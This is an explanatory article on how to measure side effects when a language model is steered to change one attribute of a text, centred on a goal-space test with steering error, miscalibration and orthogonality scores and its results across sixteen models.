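# Measuring side effects when steering one attribute of a language model's output

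## What counts as a side effect when one attribute of a text is changed

When a person asks a language model to make a draft more formal, the new version may also be longer and harder to read. Researchers call unrequested changes like these side effects. To measure them, someone has to decide what should have stayed the same and how to score it.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. The original is a chatty Reddit post, all in lower case, about a friend's farewell party. The researchers told Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to make the post more formal and easier to read and to change nothing else, which is a more demanding instruction than the one above. The post's score on their formality measure rose from 41.2 to 64.0. Its reading difficulty should have fallen, but it rose from a sixth-grade level to grade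 13.2, beyond the last year of an American high school. The printed excerpt also grew from 106 words to 117 by a hand count, and "well this happened" became "The aforementioned incident transpired".

An *attribute* is a property of a text that someone can score, such as its formality, length, reading difficulty or stance on a question. *Steering* means changing a model's output along a chosen attribute, called the *target attribute*, which the user or experimenter asked to change. A *side effect* (or collateral drift) is a change in something they did not ask to change. If a user asks only to "make this more formal", formality is the target attribute, and a change in the text's stance is a side effect. *Overshoot* is changing the target attribute more than the user wanted, such as making a business email as formal as a legal contract, and it can happen even if nothing else in the text changes.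 *Entanglement* is the tendency of two attributes to change together when someone steers only one of them, as formality and reading difficulty often do.

### Ways to steer a text and ways to score it

The simplest way to steer a model is with a prompt, a written instruction given to the model along with the text. Prompting requires no access to the model's internals. However, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that users can write "slightly" or "much" but cannot adjust the strength continuously.

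Training changes the model's parameters instead, for instance by fine-tuning on texts that show the wanted attribute, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score close to the goal. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* that many users cannot do this because they lack the computing power or the model's weights.

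Activation steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its parameters. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer passes on. Experimenters record them for prompts that express a behaviour and for prompts that suppress it, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction. They add that direction to the activations at one layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write this step as h′ = h + α n̄ v, where h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to length one, n̄ is a factor that makes strengths comparable across layers, and α is the strength. Experimenters vary α, and setting it to zero gives back the original model.

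Some scores are simple formulas. The reading difficulty above is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. In the party post, average sentence length hardly changed, from 22.5 words to 22.0, but the average number of syllables per word rose from 1.1 to 1.7. That alone adds 11.8 × 0.6, or about 7.1 grades, which is nearly the whole rise. The formality score, the Heylighen-Dewaele F-score, adds up the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and halves the result. Nouns in the post went from 8.8% of words to 22.0%, and pronouns from 20.9% to 8.7%, which together account for more than half of the gain. Anyone can recompute such scores and get the same numbers, but they cover little, since a slang noun raises this formality score exactly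 as much as a legal one.

Expertise and empathy have no such formula, so researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores a text against a rubric. Yang and colleagues score fluency as 0, 1 or 2. Ong and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 4 and average the scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This allows a score such as 2.6, so they can detect smaller shifts.

The judge can also compare a steered text with an unsteered one and pick the one with more of some attribute. The share of comparisons that the steered text wins is its *win rate*, and 50% means no effect. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. A win rate measures how consistently an attribute changed rather than how much, so a barely perceptible change that appears in every pair still scores 100%.

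There is some evidence that comparing texts is easier than rating them, at least for people. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) measured agreement between human raters using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.526 when raters chose the more natural of two texts, and at most 0.312 when they scored single texts on a scale. Comparison did not improve agreement on the strength of a style change.

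Chang and colleagues had a judge model, Llama 3.1-8B, compare source texts with their rewrites, and checked its answers against their formulas. The two agreed on 84.1% of pairs for length, 73.3% for formality, 73.2% for reading difficulty and 67.0% for variety of vocabulary, where chance would give 50%. It is hard to tell whether the judge or the formulas were wrong on the remaining pairs. The judge was the same small model that had written the rewrites, and for length it was asked which version was "more verbose", which is not quite the same as longer. Still, the two disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs on average, so a modest side effect may well show up under one kind of scoring and not the other.

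### Attribute drift and quality loss

Some researchers use "side effect" to mean *attribute drift*, a change in something that is neither good nor bad in itself, such as length or reading difficulty. Others mean *quality loss*, a fall in fluency, accuracy or safety. Two studies can therefore both report side effects but measure almost entirely different things.

Yang and colleagues belong to the second group. They test a steered model on fluency, language understanding, factual knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, resistance to harmful requests, social bias and truthfulness. They then subtract each score from the unsteered model's score, orienting every scale so that a positive difference means damage. The tests do not cover length or formality, so an answer that became twice as long but stayed fluent and relevant would show no damage on fluency or relevance scores.

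The test by Chang and colleagues has the opposite gap, because it measures four attributes but not quality. A judge and a human reviewer remove rewrites unrelated to the source, but the test doesn't penalize clumsy writing. For example, one sentence in the rewrite of the party post refers to the writer in the first person ("our vicinity") and a few words later in the third ("the narrator"), and none of the four formulas measures that shift.

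Quality loss can be severe, particularly when the experimenter alters activations. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence scored 49.3 under activation steering and about 88 under prompting, and the steered models' responses often strayed from what the user had asked.

Other cases fall between the two. Cho and colleagues found that telling a chatbot to be concise makes its answers seem less expert. This could count as drift along a style attribute, but most people who want advice would call it a loss. The researchers looked more closely at pairs in which a second style fell when it should ideally have held steady or risen, and they concede that "unintended" is subjective. Ong and colleagues avoid this judgement by counting every statistically reliable change in another behaviour. That approach is cleaner, but it includes changes that nobody would mind.

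A measurement of drift can be used to judge quality only if we know what the text is for and who will read it. Prose at a thirteenth-grade reading level, for example, is normal in a contract but too difficult for a leaflet for patients.

### Changes that the request entails

Some requests make other changes unavoidable. A much shorter text cannot keep every detail, so an evaluator who counts the missing detail as a side effect penalises the model for following the instruction. Removing filler may be enough to shorten a text by a tenth, but a cut of two thirds has to remove substance too.

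A change in a second attribute can count as a side effect if some text would meet the request and leave that attribute unchanged. Formality, for example, can rise without making a text harder to read. Changing "because she's going to italy" in the party post to "before her move to Italy" raises the formality score, because a noun replaces a verb and a preposition replaces a conjunction, yet the phrase is one syllable shorter. Making the post more formal therefore did not require the extra seven grades of reading difficulty. Chang and colleagues assume in their test that each attribute can in theory change without the others, and that every goal they set is feasible.

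For other attributes, it is less clear what counts as a side effect. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) classes some styles as borderline between style and content, because changing them loses substantial content. Changing the sentiment of a restaurant review from negative to positive necessarily changes what the review claims, but it should not change the restaurant's name.

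Researchers often measured content preservation with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the word sequences two texts share. BLEU treats every replaced word as an error, including those that the task requires the model to replace. To address this, Mir and colleagues automatically compiled a list of style words, masked those words in both texts, and compared what remained. With masking, agreement among human raters on how much content had survived rose from 0.173 to 0.297, which is still low. Since people do not agree very well on what has stayed the same, there is little reason to expect an automatic score to settle the question.

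### Why the target's own score is not enough

Suppose an evaluator scores the rewrite of the party post only for formality, and it gets 64.0. A rewrite with the same mix of nouns and pronouns would also get 64.0, even if it were written at a sixth-grade level or invented three extra guests. A more precise formality score would not help, because the calculation does not include reading difficulty or truth. The actual rewrite did lose a detail. The writer of the post says they like the girl called X, but the printed excerpt of the rewrite describes X only as an acquaintance from high school.

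Scoring only what should stay the same also fails, because a system that changes nothing gets a perfect score. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) compared several systems for style transfer, the older research task of changing a text's style while keeping its content. One of them, an auto-encoder (a network trained to reproduce its input), almost always returned the source text unchanged. *STR* (2026), a paper on a method for reducing the side effects of activation steering, treats success on the target and preservation of everything else as separate things to evaluate.

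### Side effects before 2025

Style-transfer researchers had reached much the same view years earlier. *Style Transfer in Text* scored content preservation and estimated a floor for the score by pairing sentences at random. The floor was 0.863 for positive and negative reviews, and 0.609 for the titles of papers and news articles. Since even two unrelated reviews score high, a good system has little room to stand out.

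Mir and colleagues then proposed scoring the strength of the style change, the preservation of content, and naturalness, meaning whether a person could have written the output. They ran three systems on Yelp reviews and found trade-offs among the three scores, so how a system ranked depended on the setting at which they compared it. One review began by declining to recommend a place until its management improved. A system that had to make it positive produced "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management", which has the right sentiment but keeps little of the content and does not read naturally. By 2021 the survey of styles described these three scores as the usual ones. *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) also lists them and warns that systems can get high scores on the automatic versions without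 producing good output.

This older practice summarized everything outside the target in one or two broad scores. A rewrite that hit the target, kept its content and read naturally could score well on all three measures even if it had become much harder to read. In the workshop paper *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, Chang, Wiens and colleagues (2024) examined unrequested changes directly. They tested language models on rewriting tasks and concluded that recent models were not steerable. They attributed this to "side-effects", meaning correlations between the goals a user requests and changes the user did not request.

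"Steerability" has other meanings in related work. Miehling and colleagues use it to mean how far prompts can move a model's persona from its baseline. They measure one trait at a time, so their scores do not cover what happens to the other traits. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how close a person with a goal can bring a model to the best output it can produce. Chang and colleagues (2025) define it by the distance between what the user asked for and what the model produced. They give each attribute a separate axis, which lets them distinguish overshoot from side effects geometrically.

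## Overshoot and side effects as two parts of one error

Chang and colleagues treat every text as a point in *goal-space*, their term for a space with one axis per attribute. If the attributes are formality and reading difficulty, goal-space is a square, with chatty posts in short words near one corner and dense legal prose near the opposite one. Their main test uses four axes, each running from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

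In a rewriting request, the source text is at z₀, the user's goal is at z∗ and the model's output is at ẑ. The arrow from z₀ to z∗ is the *requested movement*, and the arrow from z₀ to ẑ is the *observed movement*. If the request does not mention an attribute, z∗ keeps the value that attribute has at z₀, so the requested movement on that axis is zero and any change there counts as error.

The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the goal and the output:

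steering error = ‖z∗ − ẑ‖

The double bars stand for the length of an arrow, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values on each axis. A near miss gives a smaller distance than a complete failure, whereas a pass-or-fail check would count both as failures.

The distance does not show in which direction the output missed, however. To find that out, draw a line from z₀ through z∗ and drop a perpendicular onto it from ẑ. The point where the two meet is how far the model went in the direction the user wanted. *Miscalibration* is the distance from that point to the goal, divided by the length of the requested movement:

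miscalibration = |(z∗ − ẑ) · (z∗ − z₀)| / ‖z∗ − z₀‖²

The dot means multiplying the two arrows' values on each axis and adding the products, and the single bars remove any minus sign. Miscalibration is 0.5 if the model made either half or one and a half times the requested change.

*Orthogonality* is the length of the perpendicular, divided by the length of the observed movement:

orthogonality = ‖(z∗ − ẑ)⊥‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

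The symbol ⊥ marks the part of the error perpendicular to the request. Orthogonality is 0 if the output moved only along the requested line and 1 if it moved entirely perpendicular to it. Lower values are better for all three measures.

### One request and four outputs

Suppose the source text has a formality of 0.3 and a reading difficulty of 0.4, so z₀ = (0.3, 0.4). The user asks only for more formality, so the goal is z∗ = (0.6, 0.4). On the scales that Chang and colleagues use, the goal is to raise the formality score from 49.0 to 57.6 and keep the grade level at 6.8. The table compares three possible rewrites and an unchanged copy.

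| Output | Formality, reading difficulty | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.224 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Overshooting | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.300 | 1 | 0 |
| Timid | (0.32, 0.44) | 0.283 | 0.933 | 0.894 |
| Copy | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.300 | 1 | 0/0, counted as 0 |

For the drifting output, the requested movement is (0.3, 0) and the observed movement is (0.4, 0.2). The output is 0.1 past the goal in formality and 0.2 away from it in reading difficulty, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.224. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.333. The observed movement has a length of √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.447. Orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.447, which is also 0.447.

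The order of the three rewrites depends on the measure, and the drifting output can come first, second or last. It has the lowest steering error, and the overshooting output has the highest. Orthogonality ranks the overshooting output first, the drifting one second and the timid one last. If we skip the ratios and measure only how much harder the text became, the overshooting output is still best, at zero, but the timid one (0.4 of a grade) beats the drifting one (2.0 grades).

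The same arithmetic applies to a news article about a talent-show judge that Chang and colleagues wanted to make "much more informal". The article had a formality of 0.568 and a reading difficulty of 0.703. An unchanged copy had a steering error of 0.564, so the goal was a formality of 0.004. A version of Llama 3.1-8B that they had trained further rewrote the article with a formality of 0.000 and a reading difficulty of 0.970. The rewrite matched the requested formality almost exactly, with a miscalibration of 0.007 by the formula above, but it was 2.7 grades harder to read. Its steering error of 0.267 is nearly all side effect, and its orthogonality is 0.425.

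In Chang and colleagues' main test, the model receives an instruction instead of the goal's coordinates. For formality, the instruction is "slightly more formal" for changes below 0.2, "more formal" for changes between 0.2 and 0.5, and "much more formal" above that. Nobody could infer from "more formal" whether the user wanted 0.3 or 0.4, so the researchers sort both the goal and the output into these bins before they calculate the scores. The drifting output's formality rose by 0.4 when the user wanted 0.3, which would no longer count as overshoot after binning.

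### What the ratios leave out

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the observed movement, so it depends on the direction in which the text moved, not on how far. An output at (0.34, 0.42) lies in the same direction from the source as the drifting output, so its orthogonality is also 0.447, even though it became only 0.2 of a grade harder to read, compared with 2.0 for the drifting output. The timid output also scores badly because, although it hardly changed, most of that change was in reading difficulty.

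Chang and colleagues describe orthogonality as the proportion of movement that is orthogonal to the request. This proportion and the proportion along the request do not generally sum to 1, but their squares do. For the drifting output, the orthogonal proportion is 0.447 and the proportion along the request is 0.894, with squares of 0.2 and 0.8.

Miscalibration has a different limitation, because its formula drops the sign of the error. The overshooting output made twice the requested change and the copy made none, but both score 1, and they are identical on all three measures in the table. A user might be able to tone down the first, but the second does nothing they asked for. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model does too much or too little therefore has to keep the sign. If a model makes a text less formal by the amount it should have made it more formal, its miscalibration is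 2, but its orthogonality is still 0 because the sine of 180 degrees is zero.

For the copy, the formula for orthogonality gives 0/0, which is undefined. Chang and colleagues call copying a trivial way to minimise orthogonality, so they evidently count it as zero. The score then jumps from 0 to 1 if the model changes a single word and reading difficulty rises even slightly while formality stays the same. A model trained to lower the score could do so by copying.

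The two parts do fit together exactly for any single output. Since they are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives:

steering error² = (miscalibration × requested movement)² + (orthogonality × observed movement)²

The formula includes the observed movement, so a model can improve on both ratios and still end up further from the goal. For the same request, an output at (0.85, 0.75) has a miscalibration of 0.833 and an orthogonality of 0.537, both better than the timid output's 0.933 and 0.894. But its steering error is larger, 0.430 against 0.283, because it moved much further. Chang and colleagues point out that the median steering error need not fall even when the other two medians do.

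Dividing an error by the requested change measures it relative to that change. This is reasonable for overshoot, because an extra 0.1 is a bad miss if the user wanted a change of 0.1 (an error of 1) and a small one if the user wanted 0.7 (an error of 0.14). I think the case is weaker, or at least less obvious, for side effects. If a text comes out two grades too hard for a reader, a large change in its formality doesn't make it any easier to read.

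### When every change was requested

Orthogonality also covers errors that are not ordinary side effects. Suppose a user wants both formality and reading difficulty to rise by 0.3, but the model raises formality by 0.6 and leaves reading difficulty unchanged. The requested movement is (0.3, 0.3) and the observed movement is (0.6, 0). The perpendicular from the output meets the requested line exactly at the goal, so miscalibration is 0. The perpendicular is 0.424 long, and dividing it by the length of the observed movement, 0.6, gives an orthogonality of 0.707. The whole error therefore counts as orthogonality, even though no attribute outside the request changed and a person would describe the error as too much formality and no increase in reading difficulty.

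Something similar happens when an attribute moves the wrong way. The user wanted the party post to be more formal and easier to read, but the rewrite rose by 0.792 in formality and by 0.683 in reading difficulty. If the user wanted the two changes in equal amounts, the observed movement was nearly at right angles to the request, with an orthogonality of 0.997. Strictly, the added difficulty is a failure to carry out half of the request, though most people would call it a side effect of the formality.

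This matters for the main test because every request in it specifies three of the four attributes. In a space with four axes, three independent directions lie at right angles to the request: one is the unrequested attribute, and the other two are mixtures of the requested ones. A high orthogonality score could therefore come largely from requested attributes that changed in the wrong proportions. Telling this error apart from a change in the unrequested attribute requires looking at the axes individually, as Chang and colleagues do in diagrams that plot a requested attribute against an unrequested one.

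### How long each axis is

Reading grade and word count have different units, so the researchers converted every attribute to a common scale. They scored 8,303 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of television episodes, then set 0 and 1 at the ends of the range covering the middle 95% of texts on each attribute. The range is grade 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty, 40.4 to 69.1 for formality, 44.8 to 128.5 for variety of vocabulary, and 78 to 1,509 words for length. A change of 0.1 is therefore about one grade, 2.9 points of formality, 8.4 points of vocabulary variety or 143 words, and each of these changes contributes equally to the steering error.

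The choice of range can change how the same outputs rank. If the researchers had used a range half as wide for reading difficulty, every change on that axis would count double. The drifting output would go from best to worst, with its steering error rising from 0.224 to 0.412 and its orthogonality from 0.447 to 0.707. The overshooting output's steering error would stay at 0.300, and the timid one's would rise only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.291.

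The scale seems to me furthest from what users mean on the length axis. The axis measures changes in words rather than percentages, so doubling a 100-word post is a move of only 0.07, while cutting a fifth of a 1,000-word article is a move twice as large. The instruction "longer", without "slightly" or "much", stands for a change of 0.2 to 0.5, or 286 to 716 extra words. A model that responds by doubling a 100-word post has therefore undershot, because the target is at least 386 words. An unrequested doubling of a short text also barely registers as a side effect. On an axis based on the logarithm of the word count, every doubling would be the same size.

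Texts outside the range get the score at the nearest end of the scale. The party post's rewrite had a grade level of 13.2, but it counts as 12.9, as would a rewrite at grade 20. The talent-show article's rewrite likewise fell to a formality of 39.4, just below the bottom of the scale. The limits change these two scores only slightly, but most of a severe overshoot near either end of an axis goes unrecorded. For example, a business email may reach a formality of 1, the top of the scale, long before it reads like a contract.

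### Which attributes get an axis

A change counts as a side effect only if the space has an axis for the attribute that changed. Without the axis for reading difficulty, the drifting output would have a steering error of 0.1 and an orthogonality of 0, and would look like a slight overshoot. Adding an axis on which the text doesn't change leaves all the scores the same, but adding one that largely repeats an existing axis changes them. If the space included two readability formulas that always gave the same result, the drifting output's extra difficulty would count twice. This would raise its steering error to 0.300, the same as the overshooting output's, and its orthogonality to 0.577.

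The typical score also depends on the number of attributes measured, because each added attribute gives a text another way to go off course. If a model moved texts in random directions, its orthogonality would average 0.64 with two attributes, 0.79 with three and 0.85 with four. Real models do not move texts at random, but a score of 0.7 is still a worse result in a two-attribute test than in a four-attribute one, so comparing scores across such tests can mislead.

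Chang and colleagues call their own choice "illustrative, not normative". They used formulas rather than a judge model so that a judge's mistake would not be taken for a steering error. The formulas have quirks too, as an example in the paper happens to show. In it, the user wants the source text, "Cats are animals", made harder to read and a little longer. The paper gives "Cats are classified as Felis catus" as a good answer and a rambling sentence that starts "Say, felines are totally like" as a bad one. By a hand count of syllables, the Flesch-Kincaid formula gives the good answer a grade of 6.4 and the bad one 6.7, which rates the bad answer as slightly harder to read. One sentence is a tiny sample, and the test itself uses texts of at least 50 words, but "harder to read" in goal-space always means harder according to the formula.

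An evaluator can replace the axes with other attributes, such as politeness or factual accuracy, and keep the same definitions of error, provided there is a trustworthy way to score them. The paper's code is in MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, and the first step in its guide is to list the dimensions one cares about and can measure. The code supports custom attributes, but the developers have not yet documented how to add them.

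### Why each goal has the same weight

A model's overall score depends on which requests go into the average. Chang and colleagues argue that tests built from chat logs or web text contain too many common requests. For example, people often want a text made more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. A model that always lengthens a text when it makes it more formal will do well on a test with many requests for longer, more formal text, even though it cannot control the two attributes separately.

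The mix of requests can change which model has the lower average steering error. Suppose one model has an error of 0.1 on "more formal and longer" and 0.6 on "more formal but shorter", while a second model has 0.2 on both. If nine requests in ten are for longer texts, the first model averages 0.15, which is lower than the second model's 0.2. With equal weights, the first model averages 0.35, which is higher.

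To approximate equal weights, the researchers first spread the source texts more evenly through goal-space. They trained a simple classifier to tell the positions of real texts from random positions, then sampled more heavily from regions where real texts are scarce. For each of 64 source texts they drew 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal changes three randomly chosen attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7, up or down, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. If a text has a formality of 0.8, a goal can raise it by at most 0.2.

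This last rule is meant to keep goals feasible, but it only checks each axis separately, so a goal can be within every limit even if no faithful rewrite of the source could reach it. For instance, shortening a text by 0.7 means removing about 1,000 words, and the four axes do not measure what those words said. Even a perfect writer would have some steering error on an unreachable goal, and nobody knows how much of the measured error is unavoidable for this reason.

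The researchers also ran the test without spreading out the source texts, and the scores were similar, if slightly worse. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of texts, but it is little evidence about the choice of requests, because the researchers changed only how they sampled the texts and did not weight the goals by how often real users ask for them.

Whether equal weighting is right depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how satisfied its users will be should weight requests by how often they occur. Equal weighting is better for finding out whether a model can control attributes independently, because a habit such as making formal text long causes errors on the rare combinations. But equal weighting still depends on the axes the researchers chose, and it doesn't cover every kind of request. Every request in the main test changes exactly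 three attributes, so the test doesn't include requests to make a text more formal and leave everything else alone, although these are surely among the most common in practice.

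## What the goal-space test found in sixteen language models

Chang and colleagues ran this test on sixteen language models and found large side effects in every model family. Larger models came closer to making changes of the requested size but were only slightly better at moving a text in the requested direction.

Six of the models are from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4 turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1-mini and o3-mini), five are from Meta's Llama 3 series, two are smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and three are from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. They date from 2023 to spring 2025. A search in October 2026 found no rerun of the test on models released in 2026, so the scores below may not describe current models. A rerun would take little effort or computing time, since MLD3's code is public and even the largest models the researchers ran on their own machine took about an hour on four GPUs.

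### Source texts and instructions

The pool of 8,303 texts contains 2,996 news articles, 2,903 passages from novels, 2,116 Reddit posts about embarrassing experiences and 288 summaries of television episodes. Each is 50 to 2,048 words long. The styles vary widely, but the pool has no emails, essays or cover letters, which are probably the texts people most often want a model to rewrite.

The researchers drew the test's 64 source texts from this pool. One instruction was to make a text "longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". In the comparison of models, every instruction also included a direction not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward, but side effects still occurred.

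Each model attempted each of the 2,048 requests once. Filtering out unrelated rewrites, refusals and endless repetition removed at most 24 rewrites from any model's results.

### How the test scores vocabulary and formality

The researchers measure variety of vocabulary with the measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD. A program goes through the text word by word, dividing the number of different words by the total number of words so far. This ratio starts at 1 and falls as words recur. When it drops below 0.72, the program ends the stretch and starts counting again. The score is the average length of a stretch. A repetitive text may reach the threshold every 45 words and a varied one only every 128, which are roughly the ends of the test's scale.

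The formality score is based on how much a text depends on its context. *Variation in the contextuality of language* (Heylighen and Dewaele, 2002) defines context as everything outside an expression that a reader needs to interpret it unambiguously. A reader needs context to tell who "she" is, but needs less of it to identify "the Bradford-born singer". This is why nouns raise the score and pronouns lower it.

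*Measuring formality through word frequencies* (Heylighen and Dewaele, 1995) reports formality scores for Dutch texts of between 38.7 and 44.1 for speech, 52.5 for novels, 62.8 for magazines, 65.7 for scientific texts and 68.1 for newspapers. The scale in the rewriting test, from 40.4 to 69.1, covers almost the same range. "Much more formal" means a rise of more than 14.4 points, which is close to the difference between novels and newspapers. The party post scored about the same as speech, and its rewrite scored between magazines and scientific texts. These comparisons are rough because Dutch and English use the word classes in different proportions.

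### Better size, similar direction

GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, at 0.429, and Llama3.3-70B (70B means 70 billion parameters) had 0.452. If an error of 0.452 were spread evenly over the four axes, the rewrite would miss the goal by 2.3 grades of reading difficulty, 6.5 points of formality, 19 points of vocabulary variety and 323 words.

Chang and colleagues compare these results with a baseline that picks each attribute's level at random and has a median error of 0.770. This baseline is easy to beat, because even a model that returned every source text unchanged would do better. Its error would equal the length of the requested movement, which averages about 0.66. That figure is a rough estimate from the sampling rule, assuming that the sources are spread evenly over goal-space and ignoring the bins. GPT-4.1's error is about a third lower than the error from returning the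 text unchanged.

Larger models were clearly less miscalibrated. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama3.1-70B, and the newer Llama3.3-70B reached 0.353. The researchers regard some miscalibration as acceptable, because "slightly" and "much" don't specify an exact amount of change.

Orthogonality improved much less, from a median of 0.816 for Llama3-8B to 0.718 for Llama3.3-70B. These medians correspond to angles of about 55 and 46 degrees between the requested and the observed movement. At 46 degrees, a text moves slightly further sideways than towards the goal. If a model moved texts in random directions, its median would be about 0.91, or 66 degrees, so Llama3.3-70B follows the request to some extent. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, as did o1-mini and o3-mini, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

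GPT-4.1 has the lowest steering error, but Llama3.3-70B does best on orthogonality. GPT-4.1's lower error must therefore come from something like changes closer to the requested size or less movement overall, rather than from a better direction. The two models' steering errors differ by only 0.023, and Chang and colleagues note that some differences between models are statistically significant but small.

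The researchers attribute most of the models' difficulty to side effects, and a rough calculation for Llama3.3-70B supports this. With a requested movement of 0.66, a miscalibration of 0.353 amounts to an error of 0.23 along the requested line. For the total error to be 0.452, the perpendicular error must be about 0.39, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the squared error. This share is approximate because the calculation treats three separate medians as if they described one request. Besides side effects, the perpendicular error includes requested attributes that changed in the wrong proportions.

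### Why size helps with one part of the error

Part of the explanation may be geometric, because larger edits in the same direction can reduce miscalibration without bringing the text closer to the goal. Suppose a request is 0.66 long and a model always moves at 46 degrees to it. If the model covers a third of the requested distance, its miscalibration is 0.667 and its steering error is 0.495. If it makes larger edits and covers nearly two thirds of the distance, miscalibration falls to 0.353, but the text also drifts almost twice as far sideways and the steering error is 0.498.

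Similarly, in the Llama series, the median steering error fell only from 0.495 for Llama 3 to 0.452 for Llama 3.3. The explanation works only if the smaller models mostly changed the text too little. The published medians can't show whether they did, because miscalibration doesn't distinguish between changing the text too much and too little.

Another possible reason is that models learn formal writing from texts in which formality comes with long words and long sentences. A larger model may learn this association as well as a small one, or better. It would then estimate more accurately how formal a text should become, but still add long words.

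The instructions may also not match the formulas exactly. A model is told to "use less diverse language" but is not given the formula, which counts the words it takes for a ratio to fall below 0.72. The model may simplify its vocabulary in a way that a reader would notice but the formula does not capture. More capable models would not necessarily make fewer errors of this kind, and the test cannot distinguish these errors from real failures to follow the request.

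### Formality rises with reading difficulty

Flow diagrams show which attributes move together. The one for Llama3.3-70B has reading difficulty on the horizontal axis and formality on the vertical axis. Its arrows, smoothed to bring out the general pattern, show how rewriting moves texts from different starting points. The diagram includes only requests that mention reading difficulty but not formality, so without side effects every arrow would be horizontal. But the arrows that start in the lower left, among easy and informal texts, run up and to the right, which means that the model also made these texts more formal when asked to make them harder to read.

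Each request in this diagram also asked for a change in length and in variety of vocabulary, which may have contributed to the rise in formality. But the researchers chose the directions of those changes at random, so their effects should largely cancel out across many requests.

The side effect was weaker for texts that were already hard to read. How the researchers set the goals could explain this. A text near the top of the reading-difficulty scale has little room to become harder, so the model was mostly asked to make such texts easier. The weaker effect does not necessarily mean that the model controls the two attributes better for these texts.

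Under these formulas, one score can rise without the other. Replacing "use" with "utilize" in a 100-word text raises reading difficulty by about 0.24 of a grade and leaves formality unchanged, since both words are verbs. But many edits that make English more formal also make it harder to read. For example, the party post has "i know x from high school", and the rewrite calls X "an acquaintance from high school". Replacing a one-syllable verb with an article and a three-syllable noun raises both scores.

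If a model relies on such edits, it should have more trouble with *anti-correlated requests*, which push two attributes against their usual association. An example is asking for a text to be made harder to read but less formal. Llama3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.535 on these requests, compared with 0.404 on requests that moved reading difficulty and formality in the same direction. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models in the test also did worse on anti-correlated requests.

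The gap of 0.131 is substantial, but even when the request matched the usual association, the error was 0.404, not far below the overall median of 0.452. The link between these two attributes can therefore explain only part of the error. The rest must come from the other attributes and from changes of the wrong size.

Anti-correlated requests might also be harder for a human writer, because formal English words tend to be long. But a version of Llama3.1-8B that the researchers trained further made the party post both more formal and very slightly easier to read, mainly by shortening the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5.

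### Whether the models add to the entanglement

A model could link two attributes because they go together in its training texts, or it could add links of its own. Chang and colleagues examined this on a small scale, using an experiment in which Llama3.1-8B answered each of the 2,048 requests 128 times, giving about 262,000 rewrites.

For each pair of attributes, a regression predicted the rewrite's scores from the source's scores and the requested changes, with a separate baseline for each source text. The residual is the part of a score that the regression does not predict. If the residuals for two attributes tend to rise and fall together, the language model is linking the attributes in a way that neither the source nor the request explains.

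Several pairs of attributes were positively correlated in the source texts, but many of these correlations changed sign in the residuals. The researchers think this suggests that the model itself shifts the links between attributes, and that the failures may not come only from its training data.

This is suggestive, but the two sets of correlations measure different things. The correlations in the source texts compare one text with another, while the residuals compare many rewrites of the same text. The two sets can easily differ in sign, whether a person or a model does the writing. For instance, long articles might have a more varied vocabulary than short posts, while longer rewrites of any one article might repeat more words. A human editor's rewrites might show the same reversal, but the researchers had none to compare. The source texts are also only a stand-in for the training data,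 which is vastly larger.

A model that only exaggerated the usual associations would produce stronger correlations of the same sign. The reversals in sign therefore suggest that Llama3.1-8B links some attributes in other ways, though the analysis does not show how. The analysis also covers only one small model, and the links may differ in the larger ones.

### How far to trust the formulas

All these results depend on whether the formulas measure what people mean by words such as "formal". Llama3.1-8B, used as a judge, agreed with the formulas on 67% of pairs for variety of vocabulary, the lowest rate, and on 84% for length, the highest.

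These figures support the formulas as a rough guide to the direction of a change but not to its size, because the judge only chose between two texts and did not estimate how far apart they were. Steering error depends on both. A rise of 0.4 in formality counts as twice a rise of 0.2, but nobody has checked whether it seems twice as large to a reader.

The formality score may also be unreliable for short texts. *Formality Score*, the documentation of a program that calculates it, quotes Heylighen and Dewaele's warning that a sample probably needs a few hundred words to be even minimally reliable. The rewriting test accepts texts of 50 words. At that length, replacing one verb with a noun raises formality by 2 points, or 0.07 on the test's scale, and three such replacements exceed "slightly more formal". In a 500-word text, the same three edits would raise the score by only 0.02. Most of the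 sources are probably long enough that this doesn't matter much, but a request to shorten a text can produce a rewrite that is too short to score reliably.

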